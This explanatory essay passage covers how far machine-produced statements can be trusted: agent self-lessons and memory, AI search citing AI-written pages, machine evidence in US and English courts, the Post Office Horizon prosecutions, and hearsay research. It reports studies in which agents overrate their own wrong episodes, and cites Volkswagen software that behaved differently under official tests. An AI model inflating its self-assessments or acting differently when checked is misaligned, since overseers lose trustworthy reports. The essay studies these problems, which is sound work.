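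An agent can also mislead itself with a note that contains no false statement of fact. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) studied agents that write advice for themselves after each run. In each of 256 invented tasks, the agent could choose between two tools. A log of 180 to 365 past runs per tool showed that one tool had succeeded 80 to 93 per cent of the time and the other 50 to 70 per cent.

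A model wrote a lesson from the previous run, and a new session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run. In the most important case, the previous run had used the better tool, which had failed by chance. The new session also had the full log, which was labelled authoritative in the prompt. One more failure should hardly matter, because if a tool has succeeded in 216 of 240 runs, another failure lowers its success rate only from 90 per cent to 89.6 per cent.

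With the lesson in memory, the 11 models tested chose the worse tool 11.6 per cent of the time. With an irrelevant note instead, they did so 0.4 per cent of the time, even though they had information about the failure in both cases. The lesson contained no new observation, since it had the same evidence root as the report of the failed run, but it turned one unlucky event into a reason to change tools.

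The effect was about 4 percentage points when the log included a statement that failures were independent, compared with 18 when it didn't. Without that statement, it was reasonable to suspect that the tool was still broken, so not every switch was a mistake. The models were all recent, but their results differed widely. Six of them, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3, clearly showed the effect. For the five from Anthropic and OpenAI, any effect was below 10 percentage points.

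Better instructions for writing the lesson reduced errors. When Nakayashiki told the writer to judge the decision by what the agent had known beforehand, the models chose the worse tool 7.5 per cent of the time. When a neutral instruction let the writer say that nothing needed to change, they chose it 3.1 per cent of the time.

Some agents also score each stored episode by how well it went and use the scores to decide which episodes to imitate. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) found that agents overrated their wrong episodes and then relied most on the ones they had overrated most. Suppose an agent retrieves an episode with probability proportional to $e^{Q/T}$, where *Q* is the episode's score from 0 to 1 and *T* sets how much the score matters. With *T* at 0.5, raising a worthless episode's score from 0 to 0.8 can make the agent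 up to $e^{0.8/0.5} \approx 5$ times as likely to retrieve it. Even if retrieval ignores scores, an agent may trust an episode more when it sees a high score beside it.

Regrading the episodes with a stronger model, or one from a different developer, did not solve the problem, because its mistakes still tended to match the agent's. Asadolahi and colleagues prove that a check can correct the scores only if its errors are sufficiently independent of the original bias. Running a program or looking up a fact is more likely to meet this condition than asking another model.

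Self-graded memory was still better than none on a test in which agents write database queries. Accuracy was 52.4 per cent without memory, 54.0 per cent with self-graded memory and 56.9 per cent after the researchers' method corrected those grades without using the correct answers.

### AI search and AI-written pages

An AI search tool can cite web pages that an AI wrote. This is strictly self-citation only if the page's content comes from the same system's output, which readers usually can't tell from the page. Researchers have therefore measured the share of cited pages written by any AI system.

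*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) puts this share at about 16 per cent across several AI search tools and at 28 per cent for Microsoft Copilot, the tool behind the football match that never took place. The figures rely on Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text and can be wrong. The 25 most prominent websites accounted for only 3 per cent of the AI-written pages, and two-thirds of the sites with such pages had just one, so banning a short list of sites would remove few of the pages.

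Search tools may even favour AI-written pages. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examined the summaries that Google shows above its search results, using questions on subjects where bad advice can lead to financial loss or death. The summaries cited AI-written pages more often than human-written ones, even when the pages ranked equally high in the search results. These rates show how often a citation may lead to a text whose author observed none of what it reports, but they don't measure error, because an AI-written page can be accurate and well sourced.

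Graphite, a company that advises businesses on how to appear in AI search, simulated the full loop. It asked models questions such as which restaurant in San Francisco is best, turned their answers into articles, and gave them the articles as sources for the next round. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) reports that the models became increasingly likely to make the same recommendations. Axios points out that Graphite has a stake in the subject and that a simulation doesn't show that real search tools are converging. Convergence is harmless when a question has one correct answer and the models have found it.

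Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with its Grok model, is a large and visible source of this kind. Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports that Ahrefs, a search analytics company, counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, or about one for every 70. A chatbot that cites Grokipedia is relaying a claim from an absent model or, if the chatbot is Grok, citing earlier output from its own model family.

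Errors in Grokipedia can also last. Masnick and Moody's *grokipedia*, a collection of Techdirt posts, quotes a Lawfare investigation that found the site had stopped processing suggested edits in April 2026. When Lawfare's writers submitted the news that SpaceX had gone public, they found that other users' requests to add it had been waiting since the day after the share sale in June. Like the store in the experiment, the site kept its old entries, but here nobody could add a correction.

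Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, nevertheless thinks Wikipedia could learn from Grokipedia, because AI is good at finding details in remote parts of the internet. An article that leads to an obscure document is useful even if it describes it wrongly, as long as the reader or chatbot opens the document and cites it instead of the article.

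## A Google Earth pin and the rules for statements made by machines

A chatbot that cites Grokipedia passes on sentences that no person wrote. A US court would probably not class these sentences as hearsay, however unreliable they are, because Rule 801 covers only assertions by a person. A federal appeals court applied this definition in a 2015 case about a Google Earth pin.

Border Patrol agents arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado near the Mexican border on a dark night in January 2003. Prosecutors charged him with re-entering the United States illegally after an earlier removal. He testified that he had still been in Mexico, waiting for a smuggler's instructions, and that the agents must have crossed the border by accident. The agents were certain they had been on the American side. One of them, Garcia, had recorded the coordinates with a handheld GPS device. The prosecution showed the jury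 a Google Earth satellite image with a pin at those coordinates, clearly north of the border.

The defence could question Garcia about the coordinates but not about the image or the pin, because she had made neither. No witness explained where the image or the pin came from, and the defence objected that both were hearsay.

In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), Judge Kozinski rejected the hearsay objection for the Ninth Circuit. A satellite image, like a photograph, shows a scene without asserting anything, but a labelled pin asserts that the labelled thing is at that spot, so it matters who placed it. If a user clicks on the map and types a label of their choosing, the pin is hearsay, like an X drawn on a paper map and labelled "hidden treasure". But if the user types in coordinates and the program works out where the pin goes, the program makes the assertion and Rule 801 doesn't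 apply.

Nothing in the trial record showed which of these had happened. The judges typed the coordinates into Google Earth and got an identical pin. They then took judicial notice that the program had placed the original pin, meaning they accepted the fact without testimony because anyone could check it against a reliable source. They upheld the conviction.

Kozinski acknowledged that a machine can malfunction, give inconsistent results or be tampered with. He assigned these problems to the rules of authentication, which require a party to show that an exhibit is what the party claims. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can do this for a process or system by describing it and showing that it produces an accurate result. If the defence had objected to the pin's authentication, the prosecution would have had to show that Google Earth was reliable and that the coordinates were right, perhaps through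 a programmer or someone who used the program regularly. The defence objected only to hearsay.

The pin was weaker support for the agents than it looked. It turned Garcia's coordinates into a place on a map, so if she had copied them down wrongly, the pin would have been wrong too. The pin and her testimony about the coordinates both came from a single source, the reading on her GPS device. The image also placed this position north of the border line, but the line was itself one of Google Earth's default labels, and Kozinski never considers in the opinion who supplied its position.

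### Dangers of a machine's own

Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that courts lacked a coherent way to handle evidence of this kind. They treated it sometimes as hearsay, sometimes as a physical object like a knife, and sometimes as the method behind an expert's opinion. In her view some machine output depends on the credibility of its source just as testimony does. She called the ways it can mislead "black box dangers":

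- **Falsehood by design.** A programmer can build a machine to give false output, or a machine can learn to give it. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that cut emissions only when it detected an official test.
- **Inarticulateness.** The output can be too vague or badly presented for a user to interpret correctly.
- **Analytical error.** The program can rest on a bad assumption, receive wrong data or run on worn equipment.

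The first two resemble insincerity and ambiguity in a human witness, and analytical error largely takes the place of faulty perception and memory. The usual courtroom safeguards work poorly for machines, since an oath has no effect on a breath-testing machine and jurors learn nothing from watching it. Roth proposed other safeguards, some of which apply long before a trial, such as standards for designing the machine, entering data and operating it. Before the trial, the other side should receive information about the machine and access to it, and the judge should test its reliability. At the trial, lawyers should be able to impeach the machine, for example with its earlier inconsistent results, or test it in the courtroom. Judges can also instruct jurors about its weaknesses, or require corroboration before anyone is convicted on its output.

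Roth also argued that a machine can be a "witness" under the Sixth Amendment, and that the right to confront it should give a defendant a real opportunity to impeach it. The Ninth Circuit, by contrast, held that the pin raised no confrontation problem because it wasn't hearsay. Roth's approach has a practical advantage, because a machine can be easier to test than a person. A technician can give a breath-testing machine air with a known alcohol content and check its reading, but Raleigh had no comparable way to test Cobham.

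Not every machine needs all these safeguards, and Roth did not argue otherwise. But the need for them may be easy to overlook. In a later chapter, *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*, Roth warned that software can seem more reliable than it is because it appears objective and jurors cannot see where it might have gone wrong.

### What a person typed in

England's Criminal Justice Act 2003 addresses one of these dangers. It also defines a statement as something a person makes, so a purely mechanical reading is not hearsay. But if a machine's output depends for its accuracy on information supplied directly or indirectly by a person, section 129 allows a party in a criminal case to use the output to prove a fact only if the information is proved to be accurate.

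Suppose an employee enters a price of £4 a kilo into a greengrocer's till, which weighs three kilos of apples and prints a total of £12. Even if the till multiplied correctly, the total can't be used to prove what the apples cost unless someone proves that £4 was the correct price. An English prosecutor in the border case would likewise have had to prove that Garcia's coordinates were accurate. Kozinski would also have required that proof, but only after an objection to authenticity.

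Section 129 expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device has been properly set or calibrated, and it does not require proof that the machine itself worked. The presumption seems reasonable for a till that multiplies two numbers, but English courts also applied a presumption of this kind to an accounting system that covered thousands of post offices.

### The Post Office prosecutions

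Until 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly. This became a burden as computers spread, and Parliament repealed the section. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes the common law presumption that then applied, under which courts assume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

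At about the same time, the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, who ran local branches and had to replace any missing money, found shortfalls on the system that they could not explain. Many of the shortfalls came from faults in Horizon, but the Post Office treated them as theft or false accounting and brought many of the prosecutions itself. According to SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025), courts wrongly convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters.

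One of them was Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed an Act that overturned most of the remaining convictions.

In theory, a defendant could rebut the presumption with evidence that Horizon was faulty. But Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of its faults. Sub-postmasters were not IT experts and had no training in forensic accounting, according to *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* in Solicitors Journal. Computer Weekly reports a lawyer named Marshall as saying that they had to explain Horizon's problems to the jury but could only point to the shortfalls. The prosecution used the same shortfalls as evidence that they had stolen the money.

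It is tempting to defend the presumption by saying that computers are nearly always right. This can be true of a system and still tell a jury little about the case before it. Imagine 10,000 branches. In one year someone steals a large sum from 10 of them, and a software fault creates an equally large false shortfall in another 10. The system has given the right balance for 99.9 per cent of branches. But prosecutors look only at the 20 with shortfalls, so

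$$P(\text{theft} \mid \text{shortfall}) = \frac{10}{10 + 10} = 50\%$$

These numbers are invented, and better evidence about a particular branch could change the answer. They show that when someone has picked out a system's most unusual results, a court needs to compare how often the system reports a shortfall when no money is missing with how often money really goes missing. The system's overall accuracy is the wrong figure to use for those results.

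### Reform in England

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence about the presumption. In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill to abolish it (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The amendment would have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

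Ministers have resisted such changes because almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, so a new burden of proof could delay prosecutions. Baroness Kidron replied that evidence so pervasive could not be allowed to "remain above the law" (Parallel Parliament, *Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill*). The amendment partly met the government's concern, since most phone records and bank statements go unchallenged and would have needed no further proof. Lord Arbuthnot also cited a letter from the minister saying that France requires a party to show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires a system to meet formal test protocols. He observed that criminal justice in these countries had not "ground to a halt".

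The minister preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, and Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment. According to *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft rules to promote compliance with section 129 and with section 117, which covers business documents. Ministers were to consult the peers who had spoken in the debate. The committee had discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. The committee's next amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), left the part on hearsay evidence unchanged.

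The Bill became law without Chakrabarti's clause, so the presumption remains. New procedural rules would not remove it, as Arbuthnot complained in the debate, but they might help defendants if they make prosecutors say which parts of a printout a person entered and prove that those parts are accurate. They would help less with a fault like Horizon's, where the software could produce a false balance even if staff entered every sale correctly.

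The dispute over such software continues. In the same debate, also recorded by Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish said that the first appeal over Capture, a program that branches ran from floppy disks before Horizon, was going to the Court of Appeal. The Post Office was opposing the appeal.

Arbuthnot had earlier argued, in Parallel Parliament's *Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill*, that computer evidence is hearsay and that presuming it reliable goes far beyond admitting it. The first claim is too broad under the 2003 Act, because some computer output contains no statement by a person. The second is right whether or not the evidence is hearsay, since a judge can let a jury see a balance from Horizon without telling it to assume that the balance is correct.

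### A proposed American rule for AI evidence

Courts in the United States face the question more directly now that software produces conclusions as well as readings. For example, a program might compare two paintings and report that one artist made both. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) thinks hearsay law is poorly suited to such conclusions because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. When a judge excludes an absent person's statement as hearsay, the party who wanted it can often bring that person to court, but a party could not do the same with a program.

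The committee sees expert evidence as the closer comparison. If an expert uses AI to reach an opinion, Rule 702 already requires her to show that her methods are reliable. But a party can try to avoid Rule 702 by offering the output without an expert. It can submit a printout with a certificate of authenticity, or call a technician who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system and doesn't know how it works.

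Authentication, on which Kozinski relied, is too weak a test for such conclusions, because a printout can be genuine even if the program that produced it uses poor methods. To authenticate an exhibit, a party needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that it is genuine. Under Rule 702, the judge must find it more likely than not that an expert's opinion comes from reliable methods.

The committee therefore drafted a new Rule 707, which the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure released for public comment in August 2025 in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2025). The draft rule applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offered without an expert, if the same conclusion would have to meet Rule 702 when a witness gave it. It exempted simple scientific instruments.

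Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice (2026), which represents trial lawyers, predicted side disputes over technology that courts already admit every day. A thermometer clearly counts as a simple scientific instrument, but lawyers could argue at length over a result from Google Maps. The Washington Legal Foundation feared in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence, presumably because it set out a way to do so without an expert. A few commenters saw no problem yet and wanted to wait. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

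Roth testified at the committee's hearings in January 2026. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, she suggested that the rule cover "computer-generated conclusions". That wording would exclude a plain reading or a photograph but still cover the painting program. She also pointed out that the existing rules let parties offer AI evidence without an expert. This is a good reply to the fear that Rule 707 would start allowing such evidence, though a formal rule could still make lawyers more confident about using it.

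After the comments, the committee redrafted the rule. The new version keeps Rule 702's tests of helpfulness, sufficient data and reliable method but applies them to evidence that is "a product of artificial intelligence". To meet them, a party ordinarily needs an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the result. In "exceptional circumstances" the court may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party must also give the other side reasonable notice.

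The draft note suggests that judges consider whether the training data represent the population in the case and whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances. They should also consider what records the system keeps or deletes, whether someone can reproduce the result, and whether independent evaluators and the other side have access. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result. A party can overcome this by having an expert explain how the system was trained and by showing a low error rate in validation studies. This exception is sensible because we trust many human skills that the people who have them cannot fully explain.

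An expert who satisfies the judge before trial need not testify before the jury, and the committee recognises that jurors may then find the output hard to question. It recommends considering a warning to jurors that machine output can be wrong. Alito also favoured relying on jury instructions in *Smith v. Arizona*, and the two approaches share a similar weakness. Jurors would learn from a warning that a facial recognition system makes mistakes, but not whether it made one with the photograph in their case.

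The redraft may not end the argument about scope. It defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives set by people, and a route from Google Maps is arguably a recommendation. But the rule applies only where a human would need to be an expert to give the same evidence. It also excludes facts that a court may judicially notice, so the pin in Lizarraga-Tirado's case would probably fall outside it.

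On 7 May 2026 the advisory committee decided not to release the new draft of Rule 707 for comment yet. It chose to have technology experts and lawyers examine the rule in the autumn, and sent it to the Standing Committee's meeting on 3 and 4 June only for information. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* instead attributes the decision to the Standing Committee, which oversees the advisory committees. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the advisory committee scheduled an October symposium on whether Rule 707 and a draft rule on deepfakes are needed and how to make them workable. A notice from the Judicial Conference of the United States (2026) set the committee's meeting for 15 October in Boston.

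Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rulemaking project amid worries about the burden on litigators and how to define AI. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Until then, judges will have to use Rule 702 where it applies and authentication rules for other machine statements.

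### Readings, inferences and repeated statements

The English academics Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) proposed three tiers of scrutiny for software to the Ministry of Justice in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*. The tier depends on whether the software is a rule-based device, a semi-automated tool or a probabilistic system. This works for a breath-testing machine or a facial recognition system, which performs one task. An AI agent can copy a reading, draw a conclusion and repeat a colleague's remark in one paragraph, so whoever checks its output has to classify each claim as well as the system.

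The three entries from the payment example need different tests:

| Entry | Kind of claim | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| The payment test failed | A reading from a tool | Whether the tool works, and whether the entry matches its output |
| The server change broke the payment test | A model's inference | Whether the premises are true, and how often the model is right about similar faults |
| The payment server changed | A repeated human statement | Whether the entry matches the colleague's message, and how the colleague knew |

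The first entry is a reading only to the extent that software copied it. If the test program wrote "payment: FAILED" and the agent stored that line, an engineer can treat it much as Kozinski treated the pin and ask whether the program works. If the model summarized 400 lines of output in its own words, it may have reported a skipped test as a failed one, and checking the test program will not reveal this error. It is therefore safest to record a reading by storing the original line with the command that produced it.

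One can measure how often a model's inferences are right, but the result may not carry over to new tasks. A technician who finds a thermometer accurate at 20 and 40 degrees can reasonably trust it at 30, but an agent that correctly diagnosed 95 of 100 expired certificates has shown much less about its ability to diagnose a server change. This is why the draft note to Rule 707 calls for validation in similar circumstances. The agent's conclusion also depends on somebody else's report, as Longoni's opinion did in *Smith v. Arizona*, so an engineer needs something like section 129 too.

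A repeated statement remains the speaker's even when a machine delivers it. For example, a printout of an email is the sender's statement, not the email server's. If the agent stores the colleague's message word for word, the ordinary hearsay questions apply to the colleague. If the model rewrites the message, someone must also check what it changed, as with police reports that AI drafts from body-camera recordings. If the entry were marked as machine output because it came through a tool, an engineer would check whether the chat software works instead of asking the colleague.

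## United States v. Boyce and the case against the hearsay rule

On the evening of 27 March 2010, Sarah Portis called 911 because the father of her children had just hit her. The operator asked about weapons, and Portis said there was a gun. When the operator pressed her, she wavered ("I think so"), then said she had seen it. The operator warned that she could go to jail for a false report, and she said she was positive.

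The man, Darnell Boyce, had left by the time the police arrived. He came back while two officers were writing their report in the car, and ran when one of them called him over. The other chased him and saw him throw a handgun over a garage. Officers found a .357 Magnum nearby and three .357 bullets in Boyce's pocket. His earlier felony convictions made it a crime for him to have the gun or the bullets. From jail he wrote to Portis asking her to take back her statement about the gun, and told her what wording to use.

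Portis did not testify. The prosecution played the recording to prove that Boyce had a gun, which made it hearsay, and the jury convicted him. Judge Williams (2014) upheld the conviction in *United States v. Darnell Boyce*, writing for the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. One of her colleagues agreed with the result but used the case to attack the law behind it.

### What excitement does to a witness

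The trial judge had admitted the call under two exceptions. Rule 803(1) covers a present sense impression, a statement describing an event that the speaker makes during the event or immediately afterwards. The theory is that the speaker has no time to invent anything. Rule 803(2) covers an excited utterance, a statement about a startling event by someone still under the stress of it. The theory is that excitement keeps the speaker from inventing anything.

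The appeals court relied only on the second exception, for excited utterances. It did not decide whether Portis's words were immediate and uncalculated enough for Rule 803(1), because she had run upstairs to a neighbour before calling and mentioned the gun only in answer to questions. Judge Williams acknowledged that both exceptions may lack a sound foundation, but Boyce had not asked the court to reject them.

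The colleague was Richard Posner, a judge known for applying economics to law. In *United States v. Darnell Boyce*, Posner pointed out that courts had stretched "immediately" to as long as 23 minutes, and cited research that a person needs less than a second to make up a lie. He also cited a study in which spontaneous lies were more common than planned ones. As an example of a spontaneous lie, he described immediately saying yes when an acquaintance asks whether his new dog is beautiful, even though Posner prefers cats.

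The study of lies does not show that spontaneous statements are as likely to be lies as planned ones. Most of what people say is unplanned, so most lies will be too, even if planning makes lying more likely. Suppose there are 900 spontaneous statements, of which 10 per cent are lies, and 100 planned ones, of which 30 per cent are. Three-quarters of the lies (90 out of 120) are spontaneous, yet a spontaneous statement is only a third as likely to be a lie as a planned one. A court needs to know how likely each kind of statement is to be a lie. The dog example shows only that quick lies are possible.

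Posner's argument about excited utterances is better because it doesn't depend on lying. He argues that excitement makes people worse observers, a criticism the drafters had acknowledged. The research on this is mixed. Sevier's *Evidence-Based Hearsay* (2023) cites one experiment in which visitors to the London Dungeon, a horror attraction, remembered less accurately when they were highly aroused, and another in which stress did not reliably harm identifications. Sevier also questions other exceptions. Courts admit some statements by dying people, though illness can impair memory and perception, and statements to doctors, though patients acknowledge lying to them. He warns that studies of the exceptions are few and should be read cautiously.

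Posner wanted Rule 807, the residual exception, to replace most of the other hearsay exceptions. He did not want courts to hear less hearsay. A judge would admit it if it is reliable, if jurors can understand its strengths and limits, and if it makes a correct verdict materially more likely. Portis's call would probably meet this test, because the bullets in Boyce's pocket, unlike the weather in *Bradshaw*, support the very point in dispute.

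Courts still use the two exceptions. In a later First Circuit case, a trial judge admitted another 911 recording under both without the caller's testimony. The judge also found the statements non-testimonial, so the constitutional right to confront witnesses did not bar them.

### Exclude evidence, or exclude justice

The general objection to exclusion is much older. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher, argued in *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827) that to exclude evidence is to exclude justice. If the only person who saw a crime has died, refusing to hear what she told her sister only leaves the court with less information. Bentham still wanted courts to prefer an original witness when they could get one without too much trouble.

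Some modern critics would abolish the hearsay rule, and others would let the trial judge admit any hearsay that looks trustworthy. Roger Park, an American evidence scholar, would treat civil and criminal cases differently, according to *The Mystery of the Available Declarant*. In civil cases, a party could use any hearsay after giving proper notice, and the judge would have no discretion to screen it. In criminal cases, Park would keep the main features of the rule to protect defendants against the misuse of government power.

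Defenders of the rule have replied to Posner. Afzali, in *Letting Sleeping Dogmas Lie*, concludes that the two exceptions can stay as they are. Richter (2015), in *Posnerian Hearsay: Slaying the Discretion Dragon*, examines the discretion a single reliability test would give judges. The contradictory rulings Scalia collected in *Crawford* make that discretion a serious worry. A lawyer deciding whether to settle needs to know beforehand what the jury will hear, so a bad but predictable rule may serve her better than a good rule whose results she can't predict.

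Another defence of the hearsay rule is that it makes whoever needs a witness's evidence find her before the trial and bring her to court. If courts admitted second-hand accounts, a party might choose a smooth one over a witness who could do badly under questioning.

Something like this happened in *Boyce*, where either side could have called Portis and neither did. Posner thought the prosecution did not call her because she had withdrawn her story after Boyce's letters. Boyce did not because her testimony would have drawn attention to those letters, and because jurors might have guessed that she was underage when their relationship began. Because the recording was in evidence, neither side had to take the risk of calling her, and the jury never saw her questioned. If the recording had been excluded, the prosecution would have had to call her or do without her account. The amendment to Rule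 801(d)(1)(A) makes calling a witness like Portis less risky, since a prosecutor could still use the recording as proof if she took back her story.

The incentive argument is weak when the witness is dead, although excluding her statements might still encourage a party to record her evidence properly before she dies, as the Canadian court suggested in *Khelawon*.

### Admit it and weigh it

England has tried the alternative. Under section 1 of the *Civil Evidence Act 1995* (1995), courts in England and Wales may not exclude evidence from a civil case because it is hearsay, however many people it has passed through. The party using it should give the other side reasonable notice. The other side may, with the court's permission, call the person who made the statement and cross-examine her. (Criminal courts still restrict hearsay.)

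Section 4 tells the court to consider anything that bears on the reliability of the statement, and lists six factors in particular. They apply quite easily to the stored entry "The payment server changed", which came from a colleague's chat message:

| Factor in section 4 | The stored entry |
|---|---|
| Could the party reasonably have produced the person who made the statement? | Yes, the colleague is a message away |
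| Did she make it at the time of the events? | No, but by the next morning |
| Is it multiple hearsay? | Yes, if the colleague heard it from someone else |
| Did anyone involved have a motive to conceal or misrepresent? | Possibly, if the colleague's own edit might be to blame |
| Was it an edited account, a joint one, or one made for a particular purpose? | A model shortened it |
| Do the circumstances suggest an attempt to prevent a proper assessment? | No, although consolidation removed the speaker's name |

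The first and last factors preserve some of the incentive to produce the witness. A party who doesn't call an available witness can expect the judge to give the witness's statement less weight. Failure to give notice doesn't make the evidence inadmissible, but it can also reduce its weight and affect who pays the costs.

The Act gives no numbers for weighing its six factors, so two judges could apply them and disagree. But most English civil trials have no jury, so the judge who weighs the evidence also has to give reasons, and a party can challenge those reasons on appeal. *Law Sheets No 4 Hearsay Evidence* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2020), which gives guidance to coroners, uses the same factors for inquests, including those in which a jury decides.

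### Do jurors discount hearsay?

American courts exclude hearsay partly because they fear jurors will believe too much of it. Psychologists began to test this around 1990. *Jurors' Perceptions of Eyewitness and Hearsay Evidence* (Kovera, Park and Penrod, 1992) describes two of the early experiments. In one, Landsman and Rakos (1991) gave mock jurors a trial transcript and varied the strength of both the hearsay and the other evidence. Participants said strong hearsay mattered more to their decision than weak hearsay, but they were no more likely to convict after reading strong hearsay than after reading none.

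Miene, Park, Borgida and Anderson showed mock jurors a videotaped trial. Some saw only circumstantial evidence, and others also saw an eyewitness, a hearsay witness who gave almost identical facts, or both. Hearsay produced fewer convictions than eyewitness testimony and not significantly more than circumstantial evidence alone. The researchers concluded that jurors undervalue hearsay. This should reassure anyone who fears that jurors are gullible, but ignoring an accurate report is also a mistake.

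Kovera and colleagues went further by measuring how accurate the witnesses were. Three graduate students watched two scenes from the film *Anatomy of a Murder*, in which a lawyer talks to his client, and described them on video after a day, two days or a week. They correctly recalled 30, 20 and 11 events respectively. Six other students watched these recordings and retold what they had heard. After a day they got an average of 13 events right, and after a week fewer than five.

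The researchers then showed the recordings to 162 undergraduates, who had to decide whether the lawyer had invented a defence for his client. All of them saw an eyewitness, and 130 also saw a hearsay witness, though never one who was repeating that eyewitness's account. The students rated eyewitnesses as more accurate and more useful than hearsay witnesses. They noticed little difference between the eyewitness who remembered 30 events and the one who remembered 11, but they did rate the fresher hearsay witnesses above the staler ones. If courts excluded whatever evidence jurors judge badly, these results would give them more reason to exclude eyewitness testimony than hearsay.

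One reason for caution is that each level of eyewitness accuracy had only one performer, whose manner may have hidden the difference. The students could also compare each hearsay witness with the eyewitness they had just watched, which would expose a thin account, but a real jury often has only the hearsay. Nobody cross-examined the witnesses. The quality of the hearsay made no difference to the verdicts.

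Sevier repeated the main findings with people recruited online. In his first experiment, 156 participants read about a theft from a shop. An employee who saw the thief either testified himself or reached the jury through one, two or three other people. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the strength of the evidence as follows:

| How the employee's account reached the jury | Average rating |
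|---|---|
| He testified | 4.09 |
| Through the manager | 3.23 |
| Through the manager and the owner | 2.88 |
| Through the manager, the owner and the owner's partner | 2.15 |

In the second experiment, a customer had called 911 and the operator repeated his words in court, so the mock jurors were in roughly the same position as the jury in Boyce. They rated the evidence 5.51 if the customer testified, 4.69 if he had died, and 3.83 if they learned that the prosecutor was shielding a poor witness from cross-examination. Mock jurors can therefore penalize a party for keeping a witness away, which weakens the argument that only excluding hearsay gives parties an incentive to produce the witness. But they had to be told the prosecutor's motive, which a real prosecutor is unlikely to reveal.

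Sevier concludes that the accuracy argument for the rule lacks empirical support. His data show that people discount hearsay in the right direction, but not whether they discount it by the right amount. A fall from 4.09 to 3.23 on a rating scale can't be compared with the loss in likelihood ratio that a relay causes. To test calibration, researchers would have to give jurors hearsay with a known error rate and compare their beliefs with that rate. The samples were also small and well educated, many participants failed the comprehension or attention checks, and none deliberated.

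The type of case may also matter. In *The believability of hearsay testimony in a child sexual assault trial*, mock jurors read trial summaries in which an adult repeated a child's account, and they believed the adult even though the child did not testify.

### What people dislike about hearsay

Sevier's third experiment used a treason trial modelled on Raleigh's. A nobleman accused the defendant either in live testimony or only in a written confession, and the defendant was convicted in both versions. Among participants who read about the live testimony, 52.5 per cent were dissatisfied with the trial, compared with 90.2 per cent of those who read about the confession. About two-thirds of the dissatisfied participants in the confession group objected mainly to unfairness rather than to the risk of a wrong verdict.

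Sevier therefore proposes to exclude only accusatory hearsay, meaning statements that intentionally implicate one of the parties in wrongdoing, and normally admit the rest. In a pilot study, participants thought a murder trial was much less fair if a detective or an informant repeated an absent man's accusation. They did not object to a phone company's record that placed the defendant's phone near the scene. But participants may have been reacting to the difference in sources, since the record came largely from machines and the accusations came from a man who might have been the killer.

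Because Portis was accusing Boyce, the proposal would have kept her call out unless the courts made an exception for it. It might also have kept Cobham's confession out of Raleigh's trial, without relying on any theory about whether excited or frightened people tell the truth.

### Do language models discount it?

An agent reading its memory store is in the juror's position, so the same question applies to it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on 500 short fictional cases. In one case, two sources disagree about whether a reference binder is in the upper or lower cabinet. The case includes the results of checks on eight earlier reports from each source, which found that one source was right in seven and the other in four.

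The researchers sent the model two separate requests. One asked which source had the better record. The other asked which location the evidence supported. Then they swapped the two records, left everything else alone and repeated both requests. If the second source backs answer B, the effect of the swap is

$$\Delta = P(\text{B} \mid \text{second source has the better record}) - P(\text{B} \mid \text{first source has the better record})$$

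A model that always follows the better record scores 100 percentage points, and a model that ignores the records scores 0.

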